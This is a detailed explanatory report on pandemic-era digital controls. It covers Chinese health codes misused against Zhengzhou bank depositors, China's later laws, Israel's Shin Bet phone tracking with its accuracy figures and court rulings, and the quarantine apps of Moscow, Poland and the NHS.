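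Zhengzhou's big data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade the night before, and claimed to have fixed them by eight. That fits the time of Jia's call, so her experience doesn't show whether the hotline or the repair turned her code green. But other depositors also reported that their codes turned green as soon as they called, and about 400 of them had planned to reach Zhengzhou that Friday. If the fault affected only depositors, the system must still have held a record that distinguished them from other users. The upgrade could have reactivated that record by accident, but only if nobody had deleted it after the June scandal.

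The codes did not stop the protests. Thornton writes that several thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch about five weeks after the first demonstration. Police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and dozens went to hospital.

### Who could write to the system

At the station exit, the health code treated bank customers as it would have treated infected travellers. An inspector who sees only a colour cannot tell a patient from a bank customer. Because the list behind the codes was false, a narrower threshold or a better contact-tracing rule would have made no difference.

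Thornton explains that local governments kept control of the rules behind their codes, could choose what data to enter, and had access to what the apps collected. At officials' request, engineers in Suzhou, near Shanghai, changed the program to track "key populations". Officials could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe and easily withdraw that status. In January 2022, Chinese journalists tried to work out what turned a code yellow in different places and found no clear guidelines. Someone with a suspicious red code therefore had no reliable public rule to check it against.

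Henan had rules on changing codes, and the five people broke them, but the system evidently let them do it. The findings do not mention any requirement for a medical record or a doctor's signature before a code could be turned red. A daily check for red codes not supported by a positive test, a contact record or a visit to a risky area would probably have caught the problem quickly, since 871 of the customers had not been in Henan.

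Appeals did no better. In June the codes turned green after press coverage, and in July many did so after a phone call, so a fast correction was technically possible, as it had been in Changsha. But depositors who called the hotline had to rely on the same city that had misused the code to correct it, and they learned nothing about why their codes had turned red.

### Lawyers and activists

Several human rights lawyers believe that officials used health codes against them too, though no investigation has confirmed it. The Los Angeles Times' *China's COVID health apps being used for social and political control* describes the case of Wang Yu, a lawyer whom the Chinese authorities had previously imprisoned. In March 2022 she travelled to the city of Datong to offer counselling, and the next day her local code turned yellow, which meant quarantine in a hotel. She argued for hours and submitted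 three negative tests before an official on the phone asked, "Why don't I change your code to green?" It turned green ten minutes later.

In August, two months before the Communist Party's congress, Wang Yu's Beijing code began turning red or sticking on a pop-up window, although she tested negative. She went to her parents' home in Inner Mongolia and suspected the fault was meant to keep her out of the capital. She kept calling the city's hotlines, and the code returned to green in late November. Another lawyer, Wang Quanzhang, who called the code "an electronic handcuff", had trouble with his while flying from Wuhan to Beijing in January 2022.

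The Beijing police and health commission did not respond to questions about Wang Yu's case. Her account is consistent with deliberate targeting, but Beijing's pop-ups also stranded people with no known political record that year. Wang Quanzhang said that another passenger on his journey had a similar problem, which suggests an ordinary fault. The Datong case shows more about the system than about motive, because an official could change the colour over the phone, so a person with a yellow code depended on that official's goodwill. The Zhengzhou case had an admitted list and a named decision-maker, but no comparable evidence has emerged in the lawyers' cases.

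### Closing the codes

In December 2022, as China abandoned its zero-COVID policy, the national government announced that it was closing its travel code, an app that used phone-network records to show where a person had been. The local codes, which mattered more in daily life, remained in use. The Los Angeles Times found restaurants, offices and gyms in Beijing still asking for them in the week of the announcement.

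About two months later, people no longer had to scan codes, but governments still held nearly three years of scans. Cai reports in *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code data* that Guangdong was the first province to announce it would delete everything its health code app had collected, while some other regions planned to keep their data for "digital governance".

On 2 March 2023, the city of Wuxi publicly deleted a first batch of one billion COVID records, with an outside auditor and a notary as witnesses. According to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*, it also shut 40 apps and banned the storage or transfer of COVID data. Witnesses to a deletion at one data centre cannot confirm that no copies remain elsewhere. Thornton cites a 2020 New York Times analysis of Hangzhou's code, which found that the app sent each user's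 location and an identifying number to a server controlled by the local police.

There were good reasons to delete the records. In August 2022 a hacker offered to sell what he said were the details of 48.5 million users of Shanghai's code for $4,000. The legal scholar Zhao Hong told the *People's Daily* that the apps "no longer have any legitimacy" once emergency management had ended. Zhao cited China's personal information law, which calls for deletion when the purpose of processing has been achieved, and argued that removing names was not a safe substitute.

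Thornton finds that few places followed Wuxi's example. Shanghai kept almost all the functions of its city app. Guangdong police had introduced a "residence code" in September 2022, linked to a person's identity number and address, which holders could use to enter libraries, museums and hospitals. Thornton describes it as mandatory for registered residents, migrants and foreigners, and regards it as a replacement for the health code. Guangdong could therefore delete its health records and still have a code for entering public places.

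Public opposition did stop one extension early. In September 2020 Suzhou tested a "civilisation code", which would have scored residents on things like traffic behaviour and volunteering and given high scorers priority access to public services. The city withdrew it after three days of fierce criticism online.

### The infectious diseases law

China's legislature passed a revised Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 September. The health ministry had published a draft in October 2020. Yang (2026) argues in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that work on the law was slow because China's way of controlling COVID was still changing, and leaders were preoccupied with zero-COVID and its collapse.

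The delay affected what the law says about codes. The draft that reached the legislature in October 2023 listed travel codes and health codes among the emergency measures open to governments. It also barred any use of personal risk codes outside epidemic control, according to *关于《中华人民共和国传染病防治法（修订草案）》的说明* (Wang, 2025), the speech in which the head of the national disease-control agency introduced the draft. *April 2025* (Changhao, 2025), an issue of a newsletter on the legislature, reports that legislators later deleted the new emergency measures, including both kinds of code, to keep controls proportionate and limit their economic cost. Changhao wonders whether the deletion was a tacit admission that some of the restrictions had gone too far.

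The deletion did not make health codes illegal. A government could try to bring them back under a clause that still allows other "necessary" emergency measures in a major epidemic. It would have to publish the measure's content, scope and duration, and explain it. If officials followed that rule, people would know in advance that buying cough medicine could trigger a pop-up, instead of finding out at an office door as happened before.

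The revision also replaced the draft's ban on using the health code for other purposes with a vaguer safeguard. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Prevention and Treatment* (2025) forbids the use of personal information from epidemic control for any other purpose. This purpose limitation would clearly stop a city from passing old scans to tax inspectors, but the Zhengzhou officials brought bank records into the epidemic system and used its restrictions to police a protest. Article 13 also requires compliance with the general privacy laws, so it may cover their conduct, but the draft's ban fitted the case much better.

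People can now challenge a restriction in two ways. Under Article 17, they can apply for administrative review or sue, and the revised version lists local governments among the possible defendants. Under the new Article 74, in the text published by the Qinghai Health Commission, they can complain to a local government at county level or above, or to a department it chooses. The measure stays in force while the complaint is pending. The government must handle complaints promptly, but the article sets no deadline, and Changhao notes that legislators dropped a plan for the national health commission to write a uniform procedure.

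Article 74 improves on a hotline with no legal duty behind it, but it falls well short of making restrictions contestable. A three-day restriction such as Chengdu's yellow code could easily expire before an official began reviewing the complaint. In a case like Zhengzhou's, the complaint could go to the same city government whose officials had drawn up the list.

The law only partly settles Chen Zhi's question about liability. Anyone who breaks it and harms a person or property must bear civil liability "according to law", so a depositor would probably still need to base a claim on other legislation. The penalties for health departments that fail to protect personal information are orders to correct the fault, public criticism and, in serious cases, discipline for the officials. Zhengzhou's officials had already faced such discipline without this clause.

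### Deletion after an emergency

The second law, on responding to public health emergencies, took effect on 1 November 2025. Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025) requires personal information processed for an emergency to be deleted promptly once the response is over. This makes what Wuxi did voluntarily a national duty, at least on paper. But the law sets no deadline in days and does not require an auditor or any other witness. Its penalties for governments explicitly cover failures to report, warn and respond, but cover failure to delete only by implication, under "other" dereliction of duty.

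The duty also depends on somebody ending the emergency. Article 49 requires governments to lift the response promptly once the event is under effective control, but no sunset clause ends it automatically. Under a policy like zero-COVID, which treated every new case as a reason to continue, officials could have kept the records for years without breaking Article 8.

Since 2022 the government has focused on early warning. Yang describes a national surveillance system that combines official disease reports with signals from digital platforms, and public channels for reporting suspicious outbreaks. In Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025), Wang Yue, a professor of medical law at Peking University, lists hospital records and pharmacy sales among the data that the emergency law will bring together. Beijing had already used medicine purchases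 to trigger pop-ups in January 2022. The new system is for detecting outbreaks, and Yang describes no restrictions on individuals, but much of the data that a future health code would use is now part of routine surveillance.

There is little sign that the codes have returned for COVID. In July 2026, COVID overtook influenza as the most common infection in tests at Chinese clinics, and *China's COVID-19 rises to moderate level activity, overtakes flu* (Zhao, 2026) reports official advice on masks and vaccines. This is weak evidence about the next emergency, because China stopped applying its strictest class of controls to COVID in January 2023. A new and unexplained disease would be a better test, and the revised law lets local governments apply those controls to such a disease without waiting for Beijing's approval.

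## Israel's quarantine orders from phone tracking

Like Chengdu, Israel searched phone records for people who had been near a patient, but it did so nationwide and for most of a year. Its results are much better documented because a statute required the Health Ministry to report to parliament every week how many people it had told to quarantine, how many of them later tested positive and how many appealed. The state auditor and the Supreme Court both examined the programme while it was running.

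The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, ran the searches. Its normal task is to stop terrorism and espionage. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes the steps. After a positive test, the ministry sent the Shin Bet the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis, and notified the patient by text message. The Shin Bet worked out where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and who had been nearby for more than 15 minutes. It returned those people's names and numbers, with the date and place of exposure, and the ministry texted them to isolate at home for 14 days. The government's lawyers described the processing as largely automatic.

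The location data came from a secret database known as "the Tool". According to *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (Cahane, 2020), the Shin Bet had been filling it for nearly twenty years with metadata from every licensed phone and internet provider. Metadata are records of who contacted whom, when and from where, without the content. People did not have to install anything and could not opt out.

People who ignored the message risked heavy fines or jail. The ministry gave the police a list of everyone who had to isolate, but the Shin Bet had no part in enforcement.

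### Measuring two metres with a phone

The ministry defined a close contact as someone within two metres of a patient for about 15 minutes. The Hebrew text of the State Comptroller of Israel's audit (2020) describes the Shin Bet's task as finding people within two metres "as far as possible", so the official definition already allowed for departures from the two-metre limit.

Phone location is rarely that precise. A network can estimate a phone's position from the masts that receive its signal, but in a city the error is often tens or hundreds of metres. Satellite positioning is usually accurate to within several metres under open sky, but much less accurate indoors, where most infection happens. When two phones' positions are compared, their errors add up, and neither method reliably shows which floor a phone is on.

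The Shin Bet's exact method is secret, but the mistakes people reported fit these limits. Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021), a news agency story, notes that one infected resident could send a whole apartment building into quarantine. People familiar with the technology told Ynet, an Israeli news site, that the Shin Bet had combined it with other methods in counterterrorism and that it couldn't be expected to be completely accurate on its own. A counterterrorism investigator can check a doubtful lead before acting on it, but in the pandemic the lead itself was enough to produce a quarantine order.

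Other mistakes came from bad records. Talia Agmon, the Health Ministry's deputy legal adviser, told parliament on 9 July 2020 that the ministry had cancelled 44 orders because of one wrong phone number. A patient had apparently given the number of the manager of the institution where he was staying, so the search followed the manager. One of the people who sued over their orders that month lived in London, according to Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020).

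### How many of the contacts were infected

The positive predictive value of the tracking was between 3.5% and 7%, depending on the period and on who did the counting. The table gives the main figures, and its last column shows the share of contacts who later tested positive.

| Period | Contacts | Later tested positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 29 April 2020 | about 79,000 | 5,516 | 7% |
| To 3 August 2020 | 499,577 | 17,719 | 3.5% |
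| 16 July to 2 September 2020, contacts found only by the Shin Bet | 376,989 | 23,760 | 6.3% |
| July 2020 to about the end of the year | 950,000 | 46,000 | 4.8% |

The April figure is the Shin Bet's own, from Ynet's *Shin Bet coronavirus tracking*, and the number of contacts is calculated from its percentage. The August figure comes from the English summary of the State Comptroller of Israel's audit, *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. The third row adds up weekly counts in *Analysis of Health Ministry Data*, compiled by the legal team of the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament (2020). The last row comes from the Health Ministry, as reported by Israel Hayom.

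The Comptroller's 3.5% is probably too low. Some contacts identified in the last days before the cut-off had not yet had time to test positive, and the total seems to count people more than once if the Shin Bet linked them to more than one patient. The Shin Bet replied that the share had risen to 4.6% by late September, and the ministry calculated 7.3% after removing duplicates and family members. Even at 7.3%, about 93 of every 100 people had no confirmed infection.

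Israel's results were still far better than Chengdu's. By the Comptroller's count, the Shin Bet flagged 28 people for each infection, compared with 16,700 in Chengdu. At 14 days at home each, that comes to about 395 person-days per infection, compared with 50,000 in Chengdu. The main reason for the difference is that the virus was much more common in Israel, where almost 97,000 of about nine million people tested positive in the nine weeks from 1 July.

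Israel also found contacts by interviewing patients, and about 24% of those contacts tested positive. The Comptroller concluded that interviews were considerably more effective. The comparison slightly favors interviews, because patients mostly name relatives and friends they have spent hours with, and seldom strangers on a bus. The gap also narrowed. Deccan Herald's *Israel's coronavirus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms*, which carries the same agency story, gives ministry figures of 900,000 people quarantined through ordinary tracing since July, of whom 63,000, or 7%, were infected.

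The best argument for the tracking is that it found many infected people whom nobody else had found. According to the Knesset's lawyers, only the Shin Bet had flagged 22,828 (24%) of the 96,760 patients between 1 July and 2 September beforehand. The lawyers' weekly counts add up to slightly more. Interviewers alone had found 35%, both methods had found 17%, and neither had found the remaining 24%. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* reports that tracking detected 20 to 30% of patients in July 2020 but only 9% in January 2021.

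### The appeals of summer 2020

The tracking stopped in June 2020 and resumed on 1 July. In the first week the ministry sent messages to 70,949 contacts, and it was not ready for the response. Agmon reported that callers waited far longer than expected and that some calls were cut off. The ministry put off sending reminders and brought in soldiers from the army's Home Front Command to answer phones. Because appealing had been so difficult, it also waited three days before passing on for enforcement the names of people who had not reported their isolation. When the Shin Bet sent corrected data after an update to the tool, the ministry cancelled about 2,400 orders on its own initiative.

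For all of July, Ynet reported 224,000 quarantine orders from phone tracking and 67,000 from interviews, with about 50,000 people released after an appeal. Israel National News, citing the same report, gives 246,000 orders from tracking, which fits the report's overall total of 415,767 better. Weekly counts by the Knesset's lawyers add up to 276,502 by 29 July.

Their analysis has the fullest record of what happened to appeals. From 1 July to 2 September the ministry notified 528,966 people, and 203,838 of them (39%) appealed.

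| Outcome | Appeals | Share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Released from quarantine | 128,336 | 63% |
| Appeal rejected | 24,506 | 12% |
| Quarantine shortened | 524 | 0.3% |
| Still under review | 20,881 | 10% |
| Quarantine ended before an answer | 29,591 | 15% |

Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or (2020), in *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing*, report almost the same success rate from the Comptroller, who found that the ministry accepted 62% of the appeals made in July and August, and 84% of those it decided.

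Such a high rate shows that something was badly wrong with the orders, but it is not the error rate of the tracking. People who knew they had been at home alone had more reason to appeal than people who had been on a crowded train. Some people probably gave up on the hotline. Clerks could seldom check a caller's account over the telephone and may have released some real contacts. The 128,336 people released were 24% of those notified, so if every release was right, at least 24% of the orders were wrong.

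A successful appeal did not always help much. Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), an analysis by the legal scholar Tamar Hostovsky Brandes, notes that people had to stay isolated until they received a decision. The right of appeal did not help the 29,591 people in the last row.

### 12,000 or 400,000 wrongly quarantined

Press reports gave very different numbers of people "wrongly" or "mistakenly" quarantined, because they counted different things.

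The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system* covers one week. A ministry official told a Knesset committee that about a third of the first 70,949 people to receive quarantine orders had appealed, and that the ministry had released 54% of those who appealed, close to 12,000 people. That figure excludes people who were notified later or did not appeal.

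Justice Yitzhak Amit gave the 400,000 figure at a Supreme Court hearing in early 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance* gives no basis for it. It may come from the judges' finding, reported by Hostovsky Brandes, that about 40% of the messages had proved unjustified "upon examination", since 40% of 950,000 is 380,000. But it is unclear whether the 40% referred to all messages or only to the examined ones. If it referred only to the examined ones, applying it to the total would overstate the errors, because people with a good case were more likely to ask for an examination.

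| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | People released on appeal | First week of July 2020 |
| 50,000 | People released on appeal | July 2020 |
| 128,336 | People released on appeal | 1 July to 2 September 2020 |
| At least 100,000 | Estimate by Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank | To about the end of 2020 |
| Almost 400,000 | Justice Amit's figure, basis not given | To early 2021 |
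| About 904,000 | People quarantined by tracking who had no confirmed infection | July 2020 to about the end of the year |

The last figure includes people whose quarantine was merely unnecessary, while the others are estimates of the number of people who should never have received an order. That number is probably well above 128,000, since appeals continued after September and many people never appealed, but there is little evidence for 400,000.

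### The government's defence

The government did not deny that the tracking infringed privacy, but argued in *Ben Meir* that the infringement was proportionate because lives and the economy were at stake and nothing else worked. Interviewing every patient had become impractical as cases rose. The ministry had looked at private companies' technology and found it inadequate, and large international firms had not agreed to help. The police could have obtained location data from phone companies, but officials found the police clearly less capable than the Shin Bet.

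By its own count, the Shin Bet had flagged almost 30% of confirmed patients by August 2020, and it estimated that it found 40 to 60% of those who were not relatives of a known patient. CTV News' *Israeli court limits use of spy agency to track virus cases* reports that Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, later said the tracking had saved 500 lives, but it gives no calculation. An infected person flagged by the tracking may already have been at home with symptoms, so the number found is not a direct measure of infections or deaths prevented.

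The claim that interviews were impractical weakened over time. From August 2020 the army helped run the interviews, and the number of interviewers reached about 3,000 in November. According to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021), interviewers completed at least 95% of interviews when there were no more than 3,000 new cases a day, and 89% at the peak in January 2021. But they met the target of ten contacts per patient in only 5% of cases in October and at most 20% by mid-December, so there were still contacts for the Shin Bet to find.

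The Comptroller also found that the tracking had disrupted one of the Shin Bet's departments and exposed some of its capabilities. The service was reluctant to do the tracking, and in June 2020 its director reportedly asked the government not to bring a bill to parliament that would have continued it.

### From emergency regulations to a statute

On 15 March 2020 the government decided to authorise the Shin Bet to track phones for 30 days, subject to the approval of the Knesset's intelligence subcommittee. The subcommittee met the next day but lost its powers before it could finish, because a newly elected Knesset was about to be sworn in. Overnight the government instead used its emergency powers to issue regulations that needed no prior approval. They took effect on 17 March for 14 days.

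Civil rights groups and a lawyer, Shachar Ben Meir, petitioned the Supreme Court. Two days after the regulations took effect, the Court ordered the tracking to stop on 24 March unless the Knesset had set up committees to oversee it. The Court also limited the tracking to patients with a positive laboratory test. The Knesset set up the committees, and at the end of March the government replaced the regulations with a decision, valid until 30 April, that the subcommittee had amended and approved.

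The Court ruled on 26 April. The law on the Shin Bet lets the government assign it other work to protect "essential national security interests", and the petitioners argued that public health was not such an interest. Esther Hayut, the Court's president, held that the clause could cover a threat unrelated to security in the narrow sense, but only if the threat was severe and imminent. "Imminent" meant that there was no time to develop a more suitable way of dealing with it. The epidemic had met this test in March. By the time of the ruling, however, the Knesset had had several weeks in which it could have debated the matter, so the vague clause was no longer a sufficient basis for tracking the population, and the government needed a statute to continue.

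The government's lawyers objected that a statute might make an exceptional power permanent. Hayut answered that the Knesset could pass a temporary one. To show what debate could achieve, she cited a bill to let police use phone locations to check that people were staying in isolation, which the government dropped after four committee meetings with outside experts. The judges also ruled, two to one, that infected journalists could ask a court to keep their details from the Shin Bet, according to the Library of Congress's *Israel Security Agency's Involvement in COVID-19 Tracing Scrutinized* (2020).

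Cases fell, and in late May the subcommittee limited the tracking to patients whose contacts the ministry could trace no other way. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel Reauthorizes Shin Bet's Coronavirus Location Tracking* reports that the ministry used the tracking for only one case in two weeks. The authorisation lapsed in June.

With a second wave building, the Knesset passed a three-week law on 1 July, by 51 votes to 38, and a longer one on 20 July that was to expire on 20 January 2021. The longer law's purpose clause refers to exceptional means "for a limited period" and to promoting civilian technology. The government could authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, with the approval of a Knesset committee, after a team of ministers had considered the alternatives and an opinion from the privacy regulator. The ministry could ask for help only when there were more than 200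 new cases a day, which hardly limited its requests, since the lowest daily count in the first week of July was 813.

The 21-day periods did not work as intended either. Hostovsky Brandes writes that the government renewed its authorisation almost automatically, and that the Shin Bet's availability reduced the incentive to develop an alternative. On 16 December a ministerial committee committed to limiting the tracking to patients who refused to cooperate with interviewers, but a third wave of infections followed and the government did not keep that commitment.

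The Knesset dissolved in December after failing to pass a budget. One of Israel's basic laws, which have constitutional status, extends any statute that would otherwise expire around an election. The government's lawyer told the Court that the tracking law could therefore run until July 2021, twice as long as the Knesset had intended. Justice Neal Hendel asked at what level of infection the state would be willing to limit the tracking, but received no answer.

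### The ruling of 1 March 2021

The Court ruled six to one that the government could no longer use the Shin Bet so broadly, but it did not strike down the law. Hayut held that the government's repeated authorisations were neither reasonable nor proportionate, because it had no clear criteria for them and had ignored that, since the summer, the number of interviewers had grown, a civilian app had become possible and much of the population had been vaccinated. From 14 March the ministry could ask for tracking only when a patient would not, or according to some reports could not, give interviewers the necessary details.

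The judges were especially worried about duration. Ynet quotes them as finding that tracking for so long was "no longer an unusual and short-term event, but a worrying practice". Under the test in *Ben Meir*, the passing of time had undermined the legal basis for the tracking. It had also made the harm worse, because people were getting used to a security service following them. Justice Hanan Melcer added that the tracking had sent people who had never met a patient into isolation, and that the Shin Bet itself wanted to do less of it. Amit complained that using the Tool so freely had revealed its abilities and limits to Israel's enemies.

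Justice Noam Sohlberg dissented, though he too criticised how broadly the government had used its power.

The exception covered few patients. Of 720,000 patients between September 2020 and mid-April 2021, about 4,500, or 0.6%, had refused to cooperate with interviewers. Ravia and Hammer (2021), in *Israeli High Court Orders Gov't to Minimize Cellular Network-Based Tracking*, report that parliament ended the measure within the month and that the law expired in July.

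Within days of the first reports of the Omicron variant in November 2021, the government issued emergency regulations that again let the Shin Bet trace carriers, this time of the new variant, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. It had also relied on emergency regulations in March 2020, before the Court insisted on a statute. Ynet's *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'* reports that the Comptroller objected to plans to revive the tracking and cited his 3.5% figure. The government let the regulations lapse in early December.

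### Breaches, deletion and the database

The Shin Bet had to keep the pandemic data separate from its other files, use the data for no other purpose and delete it, at first after 7 days and later after 14. The ministry could keep the data it received until the law expired, and for up to 60 more days for internal review. The Comptroller found that the service had mostly followed the rules but had broken them four times in ways that could harm privacy. Arab News' *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* reports that the service had failed to delete data in a number of cases.

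The law required the Health Ministry to tell patients that it was passing their details to the Shin Bet. Ynet's *Health Ministry illegally tracks phones of virus patients without them knowing* reports that the ministry did not tell 144,000 of them between 13 December 2020 and 12 January 2021, and that it blamed a computer malfunction.

Police also arrested a contractor at the ministry on suspicion of sending his former partner into quarantine four times with false messages about contact with a patient. Her repeated appeals made the appeals desk suspicious, but only after several months. As in Zhengzhou, somebody inside the system could apparently issue an order that wasn't based on an infection.

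The deletion rules did not apply to the Tool itself, which the Shin Bet had built long before the pandemic and still had when the tracking ended. In May 2021, during clashes at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, Palestinians received text messages signed "Israeli intelligence" that accused them of taking part in violence there. Some recipients denied it. The Shin Bet was using phone location under its ordinary security powers, and there is no evidence that it drew on the ministry's pandemic records. But the recipients faced a familiar difficulty, because a phone's presence near a mosque does not show what its owner was doing.

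## Phone apps for isolation in Moscow, Poland, and England and Wales

Israel used phone tracking to issue quarantine orders and relied on the police to check whether people obeyed them. In Moscow and Poland, a doctor or official ordered people to stay at home, and a phone app monitored whether they did. The NHS COVID-19 app, used in England and Wales, looked for contacts of infected people, as Israel's tracking did, but only advised them to isolate. All these systems ran on fixed rules, except for matching faces in photographs, which uses machine learning.

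### Moscow's automatic fines

Moscow released its Social Monitoring app at the end of March 2020, withdrew it almost at once for repairs and brought it back in April. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2020) describes the rules. A mayoral decree of 21 April ordered anyone with symptoms of a respiratory disease, including children, and everyone who lived with them to stay home for two weeks. No positive test was needed, so people with ordinary colds came under the same rules as COVID patients. Doctors asked patients to sign a quarantine notice, which mentioned the app in a line of small print and did not explain what could lead to a fine. People who refused to sign risked forced hospitalisation. Those who signed had 24 hours to install the app, according to Meduza's *Self-quarantined Moscow professor says she was fined* (2020).

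The app tracked the phone's location and, at random times, sent notifications telling the user to take a selfie immediately. The selfies were meant to stop people from going out without their phones. Anyone who missed a notification or failed to install the app got an automatic fine of 4,000 roubles, about $56 at the time.

By 20 May, 60,000 people had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines. Eduard Lysenko, the head of the city's information technology department, said that day that the fines totalled 216 million roubles, according to *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*. That equals 54,000 fines of 4,000 roubles each, and Euronews (2020) reported 54,000 fines at the start of June.

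Officials defended the fines by saying they went to people who repeatedly broke quarantine. The city's own figures make this doubtful, because 70% of the people fined had received only one fine. The claim could still be true if the city waited for several violations before each fine, but that doesn't fit the accounts of people fined for a single missed notification.

Many of the reported errors came from treating a missing photograph as proof of absence. Some users got the request in the middle of the night and woke to a fine. A woman whose condition had worsened fell asleep in the ambulance on the way to hospital and was fined for not sending a selfie. For others, the picture froze or would not upload. Maria Alexeyeva, a nurse who had caught the virus at work, struggled with the software for days and finished her quarantine owing over €550, more than her monthly wage.

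Other fines could not have come from a failed selfie, because the person did not have the app at the time. Grigory Sakharov received six fines, two of them for days when he was still in hospital and had not yet installed the app. Svetlana Bystrova never installed it, but two of her four fines were for leaving her flat, as detected by the app. The journalist Alexander Murashev was fined for not using the app during a period before its release. The best-known case was Irina Karabulatova, a professor who had been bedridden for a year. She had a sore throat but no COVID diagnosis, and her doctor told her she probably didn't need the app. She tried to install it anyway, failed, and received two fines.

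Frequent checks make this kind of error very common even when each check is fairly reliable. Suppose, hypothetically, that the app sent three requests a day and that 1% of them failed for innocent reasons. Over 14 days a perfectly obedient user would get 42 requests, and the chance of at least one innocent failure would be

$$1 - 0.99^{42} = 34\%.$$

The monitoring could also last longer than the quarantine, because the app did not shut down until ten days after the user obtained a certificate that their sick leave was over. In the example above, ten more days would raise the chance of a wrongful fine to 52%. To get the certificate, the user had to go to a clinic with the app still running and risk another fine for going out.

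Few people got their money back in the first two months. By the end of May the city had received more than 2,500 complaints and people had filed more than 200 lawsuits, according to The Mining Journal's *Virus-tracking app angers 1000s in Moscow with fines* (2020). Complaints amounted to under 5% of fines, whereas 39% of the people whom Israel notified that summer appealed. This difference is weak evidence about accuracy, because people may not think it worthwhile to sue over a $56 fine but would usually make a phone call to avoid two weeks at home.

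Leonid Solovyov, a lawyer at the legal aid group Apologia Protesta who was helping more than 100 people, told Euronews that appeals did not work, that the authorities relied only on the app's data, and that people who were fined had to prove they had done nothing wrong. The Siracusa Principles instead put the burden on the state to justify a restriction. Innocence is also hard to prove for people who live alone, because nobody can confirm that they were asleep. In Republic World's *Patients critical of Russia virus tracking app* (2020), Solovyov said some fines were being overturned, but that this was "mostly done for show in the most scandalous cases". The city cancelled Karabulatova's fines and apologised after national news coverage.

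The city also cancelled 468 fines, fewer than 1% of the total, because the app had requested those selfies at night. It could find these cases in its own records without waiting for complaints, and could have done the same for fines covering dates before a user had installed the app. Lysenko had earlier said that "no fines were issued by mistake". Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council urged the city to cancel all the fines, but the mayor's deputy chief of staff ruled out an amnesty, saying that people could appeal.

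Moscow kept the tracking data for a year, although each quarantine lasted two weeks. Human Rights Watch argued that this was neither necessary nor proportionate. It also warned that the app could discourage people from seeking tests or medical care. The April decree made this a serious risk, because a doctor's visit about a cough could put a whole household under quarantine.

### Poland's twenty-minute selfie

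Poland introduced a similar app, Kwarantanna domowa ("home quarantine"), in March 2020, at first as an alternative to frequent police visits. From 1 April it was compulsory for people in quarantine, including travellers returning from abroad, unless they declared that they had no suitable phone or had a disability that prevented them from using one.

The user took a reference photograph when registering. Text messages then arrived at unpredictable times, and the user had 20 minutes to take a selfie in the app. Software compared the face with the reference photograph and the phone's location with the quarantine address. The face check could catch someone who had left the phone at home with a relative, and the location check could catch someone who had taken it on a walk.

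When the user missed the deadline or a check failed, the system alerted the police, who could call or visit. The penalty for breaking quarantine was up to 30,000 złoty (roughly €6,600), far higher than in Moscow, but a failed selfie did not lead to it directly. If a user had slept through a request, an officer who visited could see that he had not gone out. In Moscow, each such failure led to a fine, whereas in Poland many people who had stayed home could fail checks and the main harm would be wasted police visits.

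A police visit could correct only a mistake about whether someone was at home. A person whom the authorities had quarantined by mistake would have passed every check and remained confined. The retention rules were also poor. Under the terms published at launch, the government could keep users' personal data for six years, except for photographs, which it was to delete when the account closed. The stated reason was that legal claims might arise in that time, but this would justify keeping only the records of disputed cases.

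### How the NHS app found contacts

Britain's first design for a tracing app would have sent records of contacts to a central database. In a trial on the Isle of Wight in May 2020, the app detected very few iPhones because Apple restricted Bluetooth use by apps running in the background. In June the government abandoned this design for exposure notification, a system that Apple and Google had built into their phones. Appelman, van Brakel and colleagues (2021), in *Automating COVID responses*, remark that these two companies arguably did more than the European Union to standardise tracing apps. The new app launched in England and Wales on 24 September.

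With exposure notification, each phone generated a new random key every day and used it to produce short codes, which changed every 10 to 20 minutes. The phone broadcast the current code by Bluetooth. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for 14 days, along with the time and signal strength. Nobody could tell from a code whose phone had sent it.

When a user tested positive and entered the result, the app asked for permission to share it. If the user agreed, their phone uploaded its recent daily keys to a server. Every other user's phone regularly downloaded the new keys, regenerated the codes each key would have produced, searched its own memory for them and scored any matches. The server held a list of keys from infected people, without names or places, and the government did not learn who had met whom.

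If a phone found a match, it calculated a risk score from three things: how close the phones had been, for how long, and how infectious the other person was likely to have been on that day. Infectiousness depended on the number of days between the meeting and the start of the patient's symptoms, or the date of the test if there were none. In simplified form, the score is a product,

$$\text{score} = \text{minutes} \times \text{distance weight} \times \text{infectiousness weight},$$

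and the app sent an alert if the score passed a threshold. The threshold corresponded roughly to 15 minutes at two metres from someone near the peak of infectiousness.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The distance weight is 1 up to one metre and then falls with the square of the distance, so it is 1/4 at two metres and 1/9 at three. The infectiousness weight is 1 around the start of symptoms and 0.3 some days later. Fifteen minutes at two metres from a patient at peak infectiousness gives a threshold of 15 × 1/4 × 1 = 3.75.

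| Encounter | Minutes | Distance measured | Infectiousness weight | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee with a colleague | 10 | 1 m | 1 | 10.0 | Yes |
| The same coffee, some days later in the illness | 10 | 1 m | 0.3 | 3.0 | No |
| Queue at a shop | 14 | 2 m | 1 | 3.5 | No |
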